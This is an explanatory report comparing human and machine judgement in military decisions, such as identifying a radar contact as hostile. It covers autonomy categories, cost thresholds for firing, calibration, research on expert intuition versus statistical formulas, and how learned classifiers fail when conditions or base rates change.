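# Human and automated judgement in military decisions that depend on context

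## What human and machine judgement mean in a military decision

Military decision-making means choosing what armed forces do, such as whether to fire on a radar contact, which targets to strike and in what order, how to move a division, or how to answer a rival's mobilisation in a crisis. Commanders have always made these choices with incomplete information and against opponents who try to mislead them. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), they have had help since the 1970s from decision-support systems, software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. Some weapons can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Comparing people with machines is hard because a decision has several parts, and a machine may do one of them well and another badly. The comparison also depends on context, the facts about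 a situation that change what a piece of information means or what to do about it.

A warship on patrol near a busy air route may detect an unidentified aircraft flying towards it. Dennehy, in an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how a modern U.S. Navy ship handles this. Its sensors detect the aircraft repeatedly, and the combat system correlates the detections into a track with a location, altitude, speed and heading. The officer in charge of air defence sees the track on a display and starts any defensive measure from there. Judging such tracks takes skill. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, used studies of how Navy crews do it to build a model of the task and propose a display to support it.

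### The four parts of the decision

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide any decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Their scheme parallels one that officers already know, the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) of the American colonel John Boyd.

On the ship, the data are the radar track, the reply or silence of the aircraft's transponder (the device that broadcasts its identity) and the airline schedules. Prediction fills in what the data leave out, and might give, for example, a probability of 0.6 that the aircraft is hostile. Judgement uses that prediction to decide what to do, weighing how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner against how bad it would be to be hit by a missile. The action may be to fire, send a radio warning, turn away or keep watching, and the aircraft's response becomes new data. In everyday speech, "human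 judgement" covers both prediction and judgement, as when people praise an officer's judgement for recognising an airliner, which is a prediction.

The split matters for automation because people can sometimes make the judgement in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat setting objectives and limits, including rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire), as the central act of judgement in war. If a commander can define in advance exactly which conditions call for which act, a machine can apply that one human judgement to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead directly to one treatment, while diabetes or depression requires a new decision for each patient.

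Air defence has both sorts of case. According to *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015), a paper on turning uncertain evidence into probabilities, the response to a contact identified as friend, neutral or hostile is normally preprogrammed. The dangerous choice arises when a contact is labelled "unknown", as our aircraft is.

Goldfarb and Lindsay go on to sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgement is. Logistics, with good data and clear goals, suits automation. Strategy, with poor data and contested goals, suits people. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but hard judgements, so they expect people and machines to share the work. They are most wary of clear goals joined to thin data, and their example is targeting error: the machine has exact instructions and a wrong idea of what is in front of it.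 A ship with firm rules of engagement and one ambiguous radar track is in that position. (Their larger thesis, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), is that AI makes people in war more important.)

### Four kinds of machine

"Machine" covers devices that have little in common. The oldest kind applies fixed rules that a person wrote. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) gives a recent example, with three rules drawn from fighter pilots' doctrine. Another aircraft is judged to be making an attacking manoeuvre if all three hold: the distance to it is shrinking, its nose points at one's own aircraft within a set angle, and it still points that way when it is behind. The output divides belief among "hostile", "non-hostile" and "suspicious", with room for belief that the evidence cannot assign to any one of them. Anyone can inspect such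 rules and see their limits. These three are meant for close-range combat, and an airliner whose route passes over a warship would satisfy the first two.

A trained classifier gets its rule from examples instead. Engineers supply cases with known answers, and the software adjusts itself until its outputs fit them. *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021) describes a related model, trained on simulated air battles, that advises a pilot when to engage a particular enemy. Pilots commonly make that choice from experience alone. The quality of the model's advice is limited by how closely the simulations resemble a real fight. The amount of training material is a poor guide to quality, as Wood and colleagues show with a South Korean anti-tank missile whose promoters cite more than 800,000 training images. Played as film, those images would make only about four to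 nine hours of footage. Wood and colleagues allow that engineers probably picked the images with care, and variety matters more than running time.

Planning optimisers search possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective. Militaries can use them to route tanker aircraft or organise supply, and related software ranks courses of action (plans stating which forces do what, when and with which weapons). People exercise their judgement in choosing the objective. If the score counts only fuel, the best-scoring route may run past an enemy missile battery.

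Large language models produce text by predicting what comes next in a passage. Vendors offer them for preparing briefings, drafting reports and answering questions in plain English. Such a model could write a fluent explanation of why an aircraft looks hostile without a reliable estimate of the probability that it is.

Wood and colleagues argue that, because of this variety, a criticism of one type often does not apply to another, and their examples support this. Ethnic bias is a serious concern for face recognition. With software that transcribes intercepted radio traffic, a more likely problem is that the system flags a harmless local idiom as suspect.

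### Advice, approval and supervision

Any of these machines can work under closer or looser human control. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines the American categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets a person stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with the academic term "human in the loop", where the system cannot act until a person approves, and supervised weapons with "human on the loop". Software that only advises is further removed from an attack, since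 somebody else has to act on its output to carry one out.

If the ship's officer does nothing, a supervised weapon will launch a missile, whereas a weapon that waits for approval, or one that the officer fires on the advice of software, will not. The Department of Defense accepts this in some circumstances. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attack, and that target objects such as missiles rather than people, are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

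Human control over a weapon depends partly on policy, so hardware alone does not determine the weapon's category. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as running missions with an operator "on the loop" who can intervene. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target, which Just Security interprets as semi-autonomous use of a weapon capable of autonomy. Semi-autonomous use can also become more autonomous during a mission. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who approves a strike on a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is doubtful whether the approval still covers what they do.

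These categories are American and provisional. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Officials were still revising the directive in September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays the Washington Post.

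### Why the aircraft is hard to judge

Four different things can make the 0.6 wrong or unhelpful, and each calls for its own remedy.

Even a perfect probability estimate leaves each case uncertain. If the probability that an aircraft is a threat is exactly 0.6, four in ten such aircraft are harmless, and neither a person nor a machine can tell which ones from the same evidence.

Missing information is an easier problem. The transponder may be broken, or the flight plan may never have reached the ship. If there is time, a second sensor, a radio call or another minute of tracking could resolve the uncertainty.

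A hostile pilot can pose as an airliner by flying an airline's route at an airliner's speed and transmitting a civilian code. More data of the same sort then only make the officer more confident in the wrong identification. Evidence that the enemy would find hard to fake helps more. The Department of Defense counts spoofing, jamming and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, alongside coding errors and malfunction. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that an adversary can poison the data a system learns from.

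The situation itself may also change. Suppose the crew, or the software, learned what normal traffic looks like in peacetime. When war breaks out, airlines reroute, and civilian pilots start flying paths that used to be suspicious. Nobody has lied and the radar works, but the old patterns no longer mean what they did. This gap between where a person or system learned and where it now operates is called a context shift in this report. Machine-learning researchers usually call the same problem in software "distribution shift". An enemy can also cause a context shift on purpose. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that when a machine solves a problem well, a clever opponent will change the problem.

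### The threshold rule

Suppose the officer nevertheless has a probability worth trusting. Whether to fire still depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Call the cost of a wrongful strike W and the cost of a missed threat M, count correct decisions as costing nothing, and let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile. Firing is a mistake when the aircraft is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire is a mistake when the aircraft is hostile, so its expected cost is p × M. Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

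p > W / (W + M)

In peacetime, near a civil air route, the captain might judge a wrongful strike to be nine times as bad as a missed threat. The threshold for firing is then 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. In a war, with the ship guarding a crowded troop transport and no civil traffic left, a missed threat might be four times as bad as a wrongful strike, and the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If an aircraft has a 0.6 probability of being hostile, the captain would hold fire in the first case and shoot in the second, without making an error of prediction in either.

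The rule is standard in statistics. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calculates a probability threshold of 0.8 for a case where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Medicine has a similar rule, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. Under that rule, a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value.

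A captain usually has options besides firing or holding fire. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that the possible decisions need not match the possible truths, and can include declining to decide. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two probability thresholds in medicine. Doctors dismiss the disease below the lower threshold, treat it above the upper one, and order tests in between. The naval equivalent of a test is a radio challenge or a fighter sent to look.

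If the peacetime costs still apply (W = 9 and M = 1), and a challenge has a cost of 0.3 in lost time and always reveals the truth, then holding fire is best below a probability of 0.3, firing is best above about 0.97, and challenging is best in between. As the aircraft gets closer, waiting becomes more dangerous, so the cost of a challenge rises and the middle range narrows. Once that cost exceeds 0.9, challenging is never the best choice, and the decision again depends on the single threshold of 0.9.

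All of this depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the judgement proves right. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if a classifier is calibrated, someone who sees only its score does best by treating that score as the true probability. Without calibration, aircraft given a score of 0.9 might be hostile only half the time. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) observes that if a system's threshold never changes, its scores need only be right at that threshold and correctly ordered on either side of it. A ship that must move from the peacetime threshold to the wartime one needs scores that are right at both.

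Legal limits rule out some acts before anyone compares costs. If the law were just another cost in this calculation, a large enough M would justify anything. Were a missed threat 99 times as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold would be 0.01, and the ship should fire on an aircraft that is 98 per cent likely to be an airliner. The Department of Defense requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. It also requires a legal review of the weapon, separate from its reliability tests. Within those limits, the Department weighs one error against the other. Under its directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, and does not mean never engaging.

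### What "better" can mean

Whether machines judge better than people depends on how judgement is measured, and common measures can give different results. Accuracy, the share of cases judged correctly, is the most familiar measure but often the least useful. If one contact in a hundred is hostile, a system that labels every contact harmless is 99% accurate but misses the hostile one.

The kind of error matters as much as the number. Two systems might each make ten mistakes in a thousand contacts, the first with nine wrongful strikes and one missed threat, and the second with one wrongful strike and nine missed threats. Under the peacetime weights above, the first system's mistakes total 82 and the second's 18. Under the wartime weights (W = 1, M = 4), they total 13 and 37, so the second system is better in peacetime but worse in wartime.

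Calibration takes many cases to measure. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who puts the chance of victory at 70 per cent and then loses. The estimate may have been poor, or the general may have been unlucky, and one battle is not enough to tell which. If the general is well calibrated, about seven in ten battles with that forecast should end in victory. Calibration is therefore hard to measure for the gravest military decisions, which are rare and seldom alike. Good calibration is also not enough on its own. If 1 per cent of contacts are hostile, a system that gives every contact a 1 per cent chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish a bomber from an airliner.

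Consistency means giving the same answer to the same evidence. Fixed rules guarantee this, but a bad rule then produces the same mistake every time. Two machines can still give different answers to the same evidence if they use different rules. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* includes a worked example of combat identification that puts one set of evidence through four formulas for turning belief into probability. Two of the formulas leave all four identities (friend, neutral, hostile, unknown) on the operator's screen, another leaves three, and the last leaves two.

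A faster prediction is useful when the ship would otherwise run out of time, partly because it lets the crew hold fire for longer. If the prediction arrives forty seconds sooner, the crew has forty more seconds to make a radio challenge.

Answerability is the hardest to measure. A decision is answerable if somebody can explain it afterwards and bear responsibility for it. Goldfarb and Lindsay fear that if judgement is spread across programmers, analysts, commanders and operators, everyone will be responsible and therefore no one will be. A court can make a captain who fires on an airliner account for the choice. If the captain fired because a model gave a score of 0.93, the inquiry also has to find out who chose the training data, who set the threshold, and whether either of them considered the waters where the ship was operating.

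## When experienced people judge well, and when simple formulas beat them

An officer with twenty years at sea may look at an unidentified radar track and feel sure within seconds that it is an airliner. Psychologists have studied whether such feelings should be trusted. Some interviewed experienced people about their work and were impressed by their skill. Others compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. The two groups mostly studied different kinds of task, and that difference is a good guide to which military judgements deserve trust.

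### Recognition-primed decisions

In the 1980s the U.S. Army, which wanted to develop decision aids for its command staffs, paid for a study of how people decide under extreme time pressure. The researchers chose to study firefighters. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers divided the incidents into 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else.

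At over 80 per cent of the decision points, the officers recognised the situation as typical of something they had met many times, and the usual response came to mind with it. They compared options at fewer than 12 per cent, whereas standard decision theory described a decision-maker who lists the options, scores each and picks the best. The officers made 78 per cent of their choices in less than a minute each, and mostly did not feel that they were deciding anything.

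Gary Klein and his colleagues named this process the recognition-primed decision. It starts when the commander matches the situation to a pattern learned from experience. The pattern includes goals to pursue, signs to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual course of action. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action and gives the order if it works in imagination. If it has a fault, the commander adjusts it or, if no adjustment helps, tries the next option that comes to mind. The commander stops at the first option that seems workable and so may miss a better one.

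One officer went through this whole sequence in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the metal supports of a sign, while two of his crew held her arms and legs. The standard equipment was a harness that fastens from the front. He pictured his crew turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and them. He also rejected fastening it from behind, because that would strain her back. A rescue strap had the same drawbacks, and he could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to secure themselves to a ladder and which buckles easily from behind, and he ordered the crew to use it. He did not foresee that a belt made to fit a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat would be too loose for the woman, and she slipped through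 and fell. Luckily, a ladder crew below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that he should have used a plain rope.

Experience also helps people notice when a pattern stops fitting. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the pattern of a normal house fire.

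The study is good evidence of how experienced officers decide, but much weaker evidence that they decide well. Klein and colleagues did not set out to judge whether the choices were correct. The officers described their decisions from memory, and the researchers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would code an interview the same way. Every officer had at least 12 years' experience, so there were no novices for comparison.

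Nurses provide a better test of accuracy, because blood tests show independently whether they were right. Klein later wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors of judgement. The paper describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it. Researchers took them through particular cases and found a range of cues, some new to the medical literature, which later went into a training programme for other nurses.

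Recognition depends on having met something similar before. One fire in Klein's study, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week, and the local firefighters had never handled anything like it. Officers there compared options or had to invent one at 12 of 22 decision points, compared with 17 of 134 in the other incidents. They did this mostly in group discussions, and eventually brought in consultants.

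### Meehl's comparison

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a statistical rule predicts more accurately when both have the same information about a person and the same short list of possible outcomes. By "clinical" prediction he meant a specialist's informal judgement. A statistical rule combines the information by a fixed procedure, using how often each outcome followed similar information in the past.

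In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) describes the earliest comparison he found between human judgement and a formula. In Illinois in the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners would break their parole. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added them up. One of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five.

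Burgess then compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Among the men he expected to keep their parole, his tally was right 86 per cent of the time, against 85 and 80 per cent for the psychiatrists. Among those he expected to break it, the tally was right 51 per cent of the time, against 30 and 51 per cent. The tally, which anyone could do by hand, roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each measure. It also gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could label a case "uncertain".

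Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies, and the statistical method was more accurate in almost all of them. The best-known later count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas did clearly better in 63, experts in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no real difference. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Recht also reports a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, in which 52 per cent favoured the statistical method, 38 per cent were about equal and 10 per cent favoured the clinician.

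In about half of Grove's studies the expert did as well as the formula, although these numbers are often remembered as a decisive win for formulas. The tasks were also very different from those in war, and included predicting college grades, diagnosing throat infections and estimating how long psychiatric patients would stay in hospital. Whether the result applies to decisions on a warship depends on why the formulas did better.

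### Why crude formulas win

When simple formulas beat experts, it is largely because people are inconsistent. An expert given the same case twice often reaches two different conclusions. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's answers, estimating how much weight that person gave to each score. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so they probably did better because they weighted the scores the same way every time.

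A small calculation shows the cost of inconsistency. Suppose that 30 per cent of aircraft with a certain recorded speed, height and heading turn out to be hostile. A common way to score a forecast is to take the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for hostile, 0 for harmless) and square it, so that lower scores are better. If p is the forecast and q is the true rate, the average score is:

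q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A formula that gives 0.3 every time scores 0.21. An officer who says 0.1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, for no good reason, also averages 0.3 but scores 0.25, and the extra 0.04 comes entirely from the officer's inconsistency.

Formulas also make better use of weak cues. Each of Burgess's 21 factors was a poor guide to a prisoner's future on its own, but the tally counted all of them for every man. According to Kahneman and Klein, statistical analysis is more likely than a person to find weak cues, and a formula then uses them consistently. They add, however, that the studies in Meehl's tradition have not produced cases where experts missed a strong, reliable cue that the formula found. People with enough practice and quick feedback normally learn strong cues where they exist.

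Recht thinks the result is close to inevitable given how Meehl set up the contest. If we judge predictions by their average score and use only the recorded data, we should make the same prediction for all cases with identical data. The formula above gives the lowest, and therefore best, score when the prediction p equals q, the rate at which the outcome occurs among those cases. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the scoring method determines in advance which way of predicting is best.

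His argument explains a lot, but it shows only that the best possible prediction is a statistical one, worked out in hindsight from the true rates. A real formula has to estimate those rates from earlier cases, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a crude estimate will beat a good expert. In 73 of the 136 studies, the formula did not clearly beat the experts. The argument also applies only to questions with a few fixed answers and data that a machine can read, so it can cover whether an aircraft is hostile but not how to defend a coast.

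### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman came to the subject through military service in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israel Defense Forces using field tests and interviews. He felt he got to know the candidates and could tell how well they would do in training and combat. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet the feeling persisted with each new candidate. He later named it the "illusion of validity".

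Klein's work with fire officers had given him the opposite impression of experts, and he and Kahneman expected to disagree when they began their joint paper, published in 2009. They ended up agreeing on when to trust an experienced person's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can observe are consistently linked to what happens next. The person must also have practised there for a long time, with feedback quick and clear enough to correct mistakes.

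A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but good play wins over time, so they can learn from experience. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. A military unit that counted everyone killed in its strikes as an enemy fighter would also get feedback that made its judgement look better than it was.

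An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein note that correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same to the expert. Confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is, even when that evidence is thin or repetitive. This matters in war because a competent deception gives its target a coherent story.

The conditions apply to tasks, and most professions involve several, so the same person can judge well on some and poorly on others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". For example, an auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. People in military jobs are also skilled at some of their tasks and not others.

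### Four military tasks

Flying meets all the conditions. An aircraft responds to its controls much the same way every day, pilots practise constantly, and a bad landing is obvious at once. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, puts test pilots among the groups with genuine expertise. However, Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms also beat people in highly predictable settings, where human attention occasionally lapses. Skill at flying also does not extend to everything a pilot decides. For example, few pilots have had to choose when to engage an enemy who carries an unfamiliar missile.

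Ambush detection meets only some of the conditions for good intuitive judgement. This assessment is an inference from those conditions, since neither Klein's firefighters nor Meehl's clinicians did anything similar. An ambusher needs cover, a view of the road and usually a way out, which limits where ambushes happen. A soldier who patrols one district every day can learn what it looks like when nothing is wrong, as the fire officer had learned how a normal house fire behaves. But patrols get poor feedback on their judgements. A patrol that suspects an ambush and takes another road seldom finds out whether anyone was waiting. A patrol that misses one finds out immediately, but the soldiers who could have learned most from the mistake may be dead. The enemy also learns, and can move to roads that patrols have come to regard as safe. Soldiers who have spent months in one place against one opponent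 probably develop useful intuitions, but there is less reason to trust those intuitions in their first week somewhere else.

Judging enemy intent is harder still. Shanteau's review lists photo interpreters among the professionals who do well and intelligence analysts among those who do badly, although both may work from the same picture. There is a fixed answer to whether a photograph shows a tank, and somebody can often check it. But an analyst who has to judge whether a hundred tanks near a border mean an invasion is predicting a decision that the enemy may not have made yet, and the enemy may have parked the tanks there to mislead. Feedback is ambiguous too. If the analyst gives a warning, the defenders mobilise and no attack comes, the warning may have deterred the enemy or may have been wrong. Kahneman and Klein add that analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, and that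 this can make them overconfident about long-term ones.

Experienced commanders' judgement is least reliable when they forecast a whole campaign. Few generals command more than a handful of campaigns, each lasts months or years, and the result has too many causes for anyone to tell which of the original assumptions were right. The closest evidence is Philip Tetlock's long study of experts who forecast strategic and economic events. Kahneman and Klein report that these experts' long-range forecasts of political events were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task itself is impossible.

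Some parts of a campaign are far more predictable than the whole. A logistics officer can estimate a division's fuel use from many earlier marches, and Kahneman and Klein list logistics specialists among the professionals who tend to know the limits of their expertise. For the less predictable parts, Kahneman and Klein favour the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and take two minutes to write down why. This can help planners voice doubts, but it does not make the campaign easier to forecast.

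Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as activities that are uncertain but have reliable cues. They offer no evidence for this, and "warfare" covers tasks too varied for one label. The comparison suits a practised air-defence drill much better than a forecast of how a war will end.

### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that a formula can omit a decisive fact, and his example of this problem has become the standard one. A statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90 per cent. Similarly, software might rate an aircraft as probably hostile because it is far from any air route and silent on the radio, when the ship's officer has just heard that an airliner with an electrical failure is diverting through the area.

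If such facts come up often, engineers can add them to the formula. Recht notes that a person may still have to observe them, since somebody must notice and record a patient's expression before any rule can use it. But there are no past cases from which to work out how much a truly unusual fact should count.

Meehl accepted that people could catch exceptions that the formulas of his day could not. He replied that anyone who claims to spot exceptions builds up a record, and that others should check how often the claims prove right. Suppose a formula is right in 900 cases out of 1,000. Someone who overrides it 50 times, and is right 45 times, raises the total to 940. Someone who overrides it 200 times, and is right 60 times, catches more real exceptions but lowers the total to 820.

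The research suggests that the second kind of person is common. Although Meehl framed his question around equal information, Kahneman and Klein report that the clinicians in his studies had more information than the formulas did. The clinicians could have noticed broken legs, yet they still predicted less accurately in almost every case. Access to a formula can help weaker judges. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, counsellors who were poor predictors did as well as good ones once they could use a statistical table, but this does not show that they improved on the table.

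Whether an override is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each mistake does. For the warship in peacetime, a wrongful strike counts as nine times as bad as a missed threat. An officer who holds fire against a machine's advice avoids 9 units of harm if the aircraft is harmless and causes 1 if it is hostile, so these overrides are worthwhile if more than one in ten is right. An officer who fires against advice to hold must be right more than nine times in ten. In peacetime, then, it makes sense to let officers stop an attack freely, even if their hunches are mediocre, and to make it hard for them to start one. In wartime, a missed threat counts as four times as bad as a wrongful strike, so holding fire against advice is worthwhile only if more than four in five such overrides are right.

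### Is human intuition special?

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the U.S. Army War College, use this research to attack the idea that people have a built-in advantage over machines. In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, an article for the college's online journal, they argue that American policy on keeping a human in the loop rests on a belief in human intuition. They fear that the belief will discourage the United States from developing machines that can make lethal decisions under uncertainty, while other countries go ahead. (People also want human control for reasons of law and responsibility, which do not depend on who predicts better.)

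Hill and Gerras distinguish three meanings of intuition. One, metaphysical intuition, is access to truth through a soul or a connection with God. They object that no test could count against the claim that people have it, because no comparison of human and machine decisions would persuade a believer otherwise. They accept that religious belief is relevant to whether machines should be allowed to kill, but they reject it as evidence of what machines can do.

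Evolutionary intuition is the gut feeling that natural selection gave our ancestors, such as a sudden sense of danger. Hill and Gerras argue that these instincts suit a very different world, and that they also lead people to believe that the earth is flat and that attractive people are cleverer. They reject the argument, made by some defenders of intuition, that machines can never match these abilities because machines did not evolve. In their view, a machine has to achieve the goal, but it need not do so in the way a person would.

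Of the arguments for human judgement, Hill and Gerras take expert intuition most seriously. They accept Klein's findings but argue that war seldom offers the conditions for such skill, because it is unpredictable, feedback is slow or unclear, and people who make bad decisions often die before they can learn from them, whereas a machine can survive its mistakes. They also dismiss the claim that people are better when data are scarce, because newer AI systems can pick up a task from a few examples ("few-shot learning") or from none ("zero-shot"). They conclude that nobody should assume human judgement is superior before testing it, not that it is inferior.

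That conclusion is reasonable, but Meehl's results support it less than Hill and Gerras suggest. They write that statistical models have a clear advantage in complex and unpredictable environments. Kahneman and Klein make the narrower claim that algorithms do better than people when cues are weak but real and the connection between cue and outcome lasts. If no such connection exists, a formula can't predict the outcome either.

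Kahneman and Klein also list the requirements for building a useful algorithm. Its designers need confidence that they have the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. A new kind of war doesn't meet most of these requirements, so the conditions that Hill and Gerras cite against expert judgement also count against formulas.

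Suppose an enemy begins sending explosive drones along civil air routes, flying at the speed of a light aircraft, which no one has done before. Neither the ship's software nor the officer has past examples to draw on. Recht concludes that in such cases the clinician and the actuary are both stuck. The software's consistency, its great strength with familiar traffic, is now a disadvantage.

Few-shot learning may narrow the gap but does not remove the difficulty. A model can learn from a few examples because it has already learned from a vast amount of other material, and how well this works depends on how closely the new problem resembles the old ones. In war, the first few examples may also be ones the enemy wants the defender to see. Hill and Gerras cite no military test of the technique. Surviving a mistake helps only if someone then finds out what it was, and a machine that fires at the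 wrong vehicle in a distant valley gets no clearer feedback than a person would.

None of this shows that people handle new situations well. The fire officer in the burning house noticed that something was wrong, and the firefighters at the pumping station slowed down and asked for help. Both responses are useful, and Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise. But people can notice that a familiar pattern no longer fits without knowing what to do instead, and the pumping station burned for most of a week.

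To find out whether people or machines cope better, researchers would have to test both against opponents whose methods were new to them, using enough different opponents to separate skill from luck. Meehl's studies could not do this. A parole board, for example, sees much the same kinds of prisoner each year, and the prisoners do not change their behaviour to defeat the formula.

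## How machine predictions fail when the situation changes

Like Meehl's formulas, software that learns from examples becomes less reliable when the present case differs from past ones, and it often gives no sign of the mismatch. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the U.S. Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. As *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own confidence was 90 per cent.

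This evidence is old and limited to one official's remarks about one program. The viewpoint and the number of missiles both changed, so his account does not show which change caused the failure. Military Times repeated the figures in 2026 and wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The gap between the program's 25 per cent accuracy and its 90 per cent confidence is still the important part, because users would have known to look again if it had reported 25 per cent confidence.

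A prediction can fail in several ways when the context changes. The software or its users could notice signs of some of these failures, but others leave almost no trace.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Simpson's program was given images unlike those it had learned from. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls such software "brittle" and blames training data with too much from one viewpoint and too little from others. Driverless car companies can film more streets, but photographing Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle is much harder, so developers increasingly add artificial images generated from real ones.

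A change of place can also make machine predictions fail. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) say that software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston may not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. They also warn against using software tuned to one dialect of Arabic to judge the public mood across the Middle East.

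Vision models have improved since Simpson's test. *LAION-C* (2025) tested them on images distorted in six newly invented ways, because recent models are trained on pictures collected from across the web, which may include the distortions used in older tests. Many models of the time had serious trouble with the new distortions, but the best matched or beat the best human observers. People had done better than machines in earlier tests of this kind, but this is no longer true, at least for distorted images.

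A distorted picture of a lorry still shows a lorry, however, and nobody designed the distortions to make it look like a missile launcher. The result is therefore good evidence about the effects of fog or a damaged camera, but weaker evidence about the effects of decoys.

### A changed base rate

Software can also mislead its users when every input looks familiar. Suppose a classifier detects 95 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless objects. Its engineers tested it on 500 threats and 500 harmless objects. It flagged 475 of the threats and 25 of the harmless objects, so 95 per cent of its alarms were right.

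The navy then installs the classifier on a ship in a quiet strait, where only 2 per cent of contacts are threats. Among 1,000 contacts there are 20 threats, and the classifier flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless contacts, so only 19 of its 68 alarms, or about 28 per cent, are correct. The classifier's error rates are the same as in the test, but an alarm is now less likely to be correct because the base rate, the share of threats among all contacts, is lower.

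If d is the share of threats detected, f the share of harmless objects flagged and b the base rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

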